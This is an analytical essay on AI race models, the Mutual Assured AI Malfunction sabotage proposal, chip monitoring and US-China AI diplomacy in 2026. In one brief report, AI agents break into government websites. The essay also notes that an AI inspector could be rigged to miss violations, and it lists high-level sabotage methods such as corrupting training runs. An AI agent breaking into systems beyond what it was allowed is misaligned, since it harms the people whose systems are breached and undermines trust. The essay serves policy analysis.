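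The hardest thing to observe is how far AI is speeding up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case an "intelligence recursion", a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The loop needs no new building, so the evidence would be in a laboratory's internal records, which might show how much of the research its AI systems had done and how quickly the experiments were succeeding. Delo notes that leading laboratories in the United States and China do not currently give even their own governments the information needed to report AI incidents. A foreign spy may therefore be looking for information that the laboratory's own government does not have.

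### A race between two teams

Two formal models examine whether rivals would be safer if they knew each other's progress. The danger in both is that someone rushes a powerful technology into use and causes an accident that harms everyone, not that a war breaks out.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

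A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The results depend on what the teams know. The figures here are for two teams, with µ at 2 and e at 1.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. The risk of a disaster if it wins also rises by 0.01, and it wins half the time. The first effect raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005 × s, where s is its safety level (at most 1), and the second lowers it by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore never helps, so both teams choose full safety and there is no disaster.

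If each team instead knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A weak team takes large risks because it expects to be behind, while a strong team can be more careful. The average risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap in capability matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team could win with a safety level just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 0.2 chance of success instead of none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. The other team could then win only by giving up safety altogether, so it has nothing to gain. The leader wins with a 0.7 risk of disaster.

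The table gives the risk of disaster for two pairs of teams and the average for all pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Knowing each other's capability reduces the danger when the teams are far apart, because the leader can take fewer risks, but increases it when they are close. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, two teams of any strength take big risks if they are close. As µ rises, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, which is why this knowledge raises the danger on average.

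The result reverses when µ and e are both 0.5, so that capability matters less and the teams mind losing less. The risk is then 0.78 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.67 when each knows both. It is 0.50 when neither team knows either capability, which is always the safest case in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep their progress secret when capability or enmity is high, although they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

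### When information lowers the danger

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 99 percent if m is 50.

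Whether states should know each other's capabilities depends mainly on m, which measures how decisive a lead in capability is. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with enmity at 0.9 and µ, which sets how widely capabilities can differ, at 1.44. In that example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own when m is below 6, and riskier when m is above 6. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Public knowledge is worse only if the race is decisive, the states are hostile and their capabilities can differ widely. It is still safest if states do not know even their own capability, but no real government is in that position.

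Luck changes the comparison because it makes cutting corners less useful. Two states that know they are close will stay careful if a small lead hardly improves their chances. A state that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change its behaviour as luck matters more, so it keeps taking risks it might have avoided if it had known it was too far behind to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four possible situations with historical cases:

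| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

After Sputnik, President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that had been repeatedly delayed. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but it was publicly known how far they were behind the nuclear powers, so they had little to gain from racing. South Africa built its bombs in secret and set off no race. The missile gap fits this pattern less well, because Khrushchev's boasts misled the Americans into building more missiles, but they did not build them carelessly.

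A race can become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the government spent far more on the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that disclosure helps most while a technology is new and is most dangerous near the end of the race.

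Spying that shows two AI laboratories to be months apart could make both less careful if each believes that a lead of a few months will decide the race. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can itself add to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence and finds that rivals deploy early however large the shared disaster would be, because they would lose so much by coming second.

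None of these models includes espionage. The states' knowledge is fixed at the start, exact, and the same on both sides, so the results don't cover a state that sees its rival clearly while the rival sees nothing, or one that relies on unreliable reports. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest espionage as a subject for later work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, want states to spy on each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage the dangerous ones. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

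Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that builds it and keeps control of it could dominate the others, and that losing control would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and a state that expects them to do so will not try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

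They set out a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spying on laboratories' staff messages, phones and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training of a model or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

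Spying comes first because a saboteur has to know what to target. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy. They write that a single undisclosed flaw in the Slack messaging service or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They doubt that laboratories could protect themselves by moving underground, since construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise the sites.

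They also propose ways to stop sabotage from growing into a war. States should explain the steps of escalation in advance so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for something worse, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare the agreement not to fortify to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. They also want chips kept away from extremist groups and small hostile states, which threats might not deter.

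Sabotage that nobody notices slows one project but cannot deter a rival, who learns nothing from it. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong for no clear reason, since the victim may never notice the sabotage, and this conflicts with their proposal's aim of deterrence. The same uncertainty means that a laboratory may blame a foreign government when an ordinary bug ruins its training run.

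### Can anyone see the decisive step?

The main objection to MAIM is that a rival's most important progress may be invisible. Under nuclear deterrence, a state responds to an attack it cannot miss, but under MAIM it has to act before a rival's project succeeds. If the decisive step is a better training method, or AI that starts to do most of the research, the data centre may look the same before and after. A state that relies on outward signs could act too late, or sabotage a large but harmless project while a smaller one succeeds.

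*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that satellites are only one way to watch a rival's AI laboratories, since hackers or insiders can read what researchers tell each other. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not depend on spies. Yet they list monitoring rival AI projects and defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, meaning problems with no clear test of success and no lasting technical fix.

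The reply is convincing if the last stage of development takes many months and involves hundreds of people, since one of them is likely to write something revealing. It is much weaker if a small team can finish in a few weeks. The proposal also gives laboratories a reason to make spying harder. If they know foreign agencies read their messages, they can move sensitive work onto isolated networks or share it with fewer people, as India did before its nuclear tests.

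Even with good intelligence, governments may disagree about when to act, as the United States and Israel did over Iran's programme in 2025. There is no agreed measure for AI comparable to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Two analysts could read the same laboratory's internal messages and disagree about whether AI was doing a tenth or half of the research, and about what share would be too much.

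### What a mediocre spy would do

A realistic spy on an AI laboratory might be right about seven times in ten. The model by Jelnov and colleagues, used earlier for Iraq, suggests the consequences if we treat the hidden bomb as a dangerous AI project and the strike as sabotage that always stops it, and leave out inspection.

The result depends heavily on how well a state does without a dangerous project. In the earlier example, where running such a project undisturbed is worth 1, a state without one got 0.15 if its rival left it alone and 0.1 if its rival attacked it by mistake. A state that profits from ordinary AI might instead get 0.6 and 0.5. The last row also assumes that an attacker using covert sabotage loses only 0.2, instead of 0.8, when it attacks a harmless project. The figures are illustrative, and all the rows use a precision of 0.7.

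| | Chance of a dangerous project | Chance of sabotage | Share of sabotage that hits a harmless state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State gains little from ordinary AI | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| State gains much from ordinary AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| State gains much, and mistakes are cheap | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

In the first row the state has little to lose, so it usually runs the dangerous project. Its rival knows this and distrusts clean reports, so it attacks after 62 percent of them, as well as after every alarm. A state that did not run the project is still attacked 74 percent of the time.

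In the second row the state has more to lose, so the rival never attacks after a clean report and attacks after only about 60 percent of alarms. The chance that a harmless state is attacked falls to 18 percent, even though the spying is no more accurate. This supports the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, because a state that can count on keeping its ordinary AI business has less reason to gamble on a dangerous project.

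When sabotage has little downside for the attacker, it deters more projects but also makes the attacker less careful. In the third row, the attacker will act on a 22 percent chance of a dangerous project. Of every 100 states, about 11 run a dangerous project. Sabotage hits about 21 states, 16 of which are harmless.

These figures assume that both sides know how precise the spy is. Overconfidence in a poor spy, as happened over Iraq, would make mistaken sabotage more likely. Analysts could easily become overconfident about AI, because a precise count of chips could make them too sure of their much weaker judgement about what the chips were for.

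Sabotage can also make the target harder to observe, as the bombing of Iran's plants did. A laboratory that discovered a foreign intruder would probably replace its equipment, screen its staff and publish less. In Bas and Coe's model, silence alone raises the watcher's suspicion, so sabotage might delay a project yet leave the attacker more worried about it. Ruining a training run also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact, so the laboratory can start again.

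### Counting chips by agreement

States could agree to monitor chips and data centres instead of spying on laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium by recording shipments, checking inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. Their main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the United States and China could use the same records to watch each other.

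Chip monitoring could check a limit on how much computing power a country has or how much it puts in one place. It suits AI as satellites suited missile silos, because large data centres also take a long time to build and are hard to hide. It could not show what methods a laboratory uses, and better methods would weaken any fixed limit. If laboratories needed half as many chips each year for the same work, a limit of 100,000 chips would allow as much progress after two years as 400,000 chips had allowed at the start. The two sides would have to keep lowering the limit.

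Closer monitoring of an AI laboratory exposes more that an attacker or competitor could use. Rivals can already see where the large data centres are, so a count of the chips inside would help an attacker as little as a count of battleships in a shipyard did. Inspectors inside the building could also see the cooling systems and power connections, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as targets for cyberattacks. They might even see customers' data or the laboratory's own methods, which a competitor would want to steal. The transparency-security trade-off is therefore mild for counting chips but severe for checking what they do, which is the check that would reveal a dangerous project.

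Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect data centres, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector would examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not rigged the inspector to miss violations or send back secrets, and checking complex software for hidden behaviour is much harder than checking a scanner.

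They also mention off-switches that states control jointly. These would make sabotage unnecessary, but a switch that one side could use alone would be a weapon. A feature that reports a chip's location raises a similar but smaller worry, because the chip's owner has to trust that the feature does nothing else.

Satellite photography was tolerable in 1972 partly because missile submarines could hide at sea. A state cannot hide its largest data centres that way, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable. Beijing and Washington would have to accept inspection of sites they could not defend, by a rival that had reserved the right to attack them.

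### The US-China dialogue

The two governments' agreements so far are much more modest. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation.

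On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as a proposal that the two governments were still developing. Trump and Xi had not settled its details when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

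The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action by itself (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The understanding appeared in no written statement from the summit (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

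None of this lets either country verify what the other's laboratories are doing. The incident channel could still help keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, Veja reports. If such an agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might suspect American sabotage, especially if Washington had adopted a policy like MAIM. A prompt warning from Washington would make the accident easier to believe. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the laboratory's records of what the agent did, which might also show how the laboratory works.

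Washington might not have the records to send. No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo. Leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell regulators about them or meet a reporting deadline. The main American centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

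The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the country's best experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. In the United States, a new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to collect reports of hacking and other AI incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.
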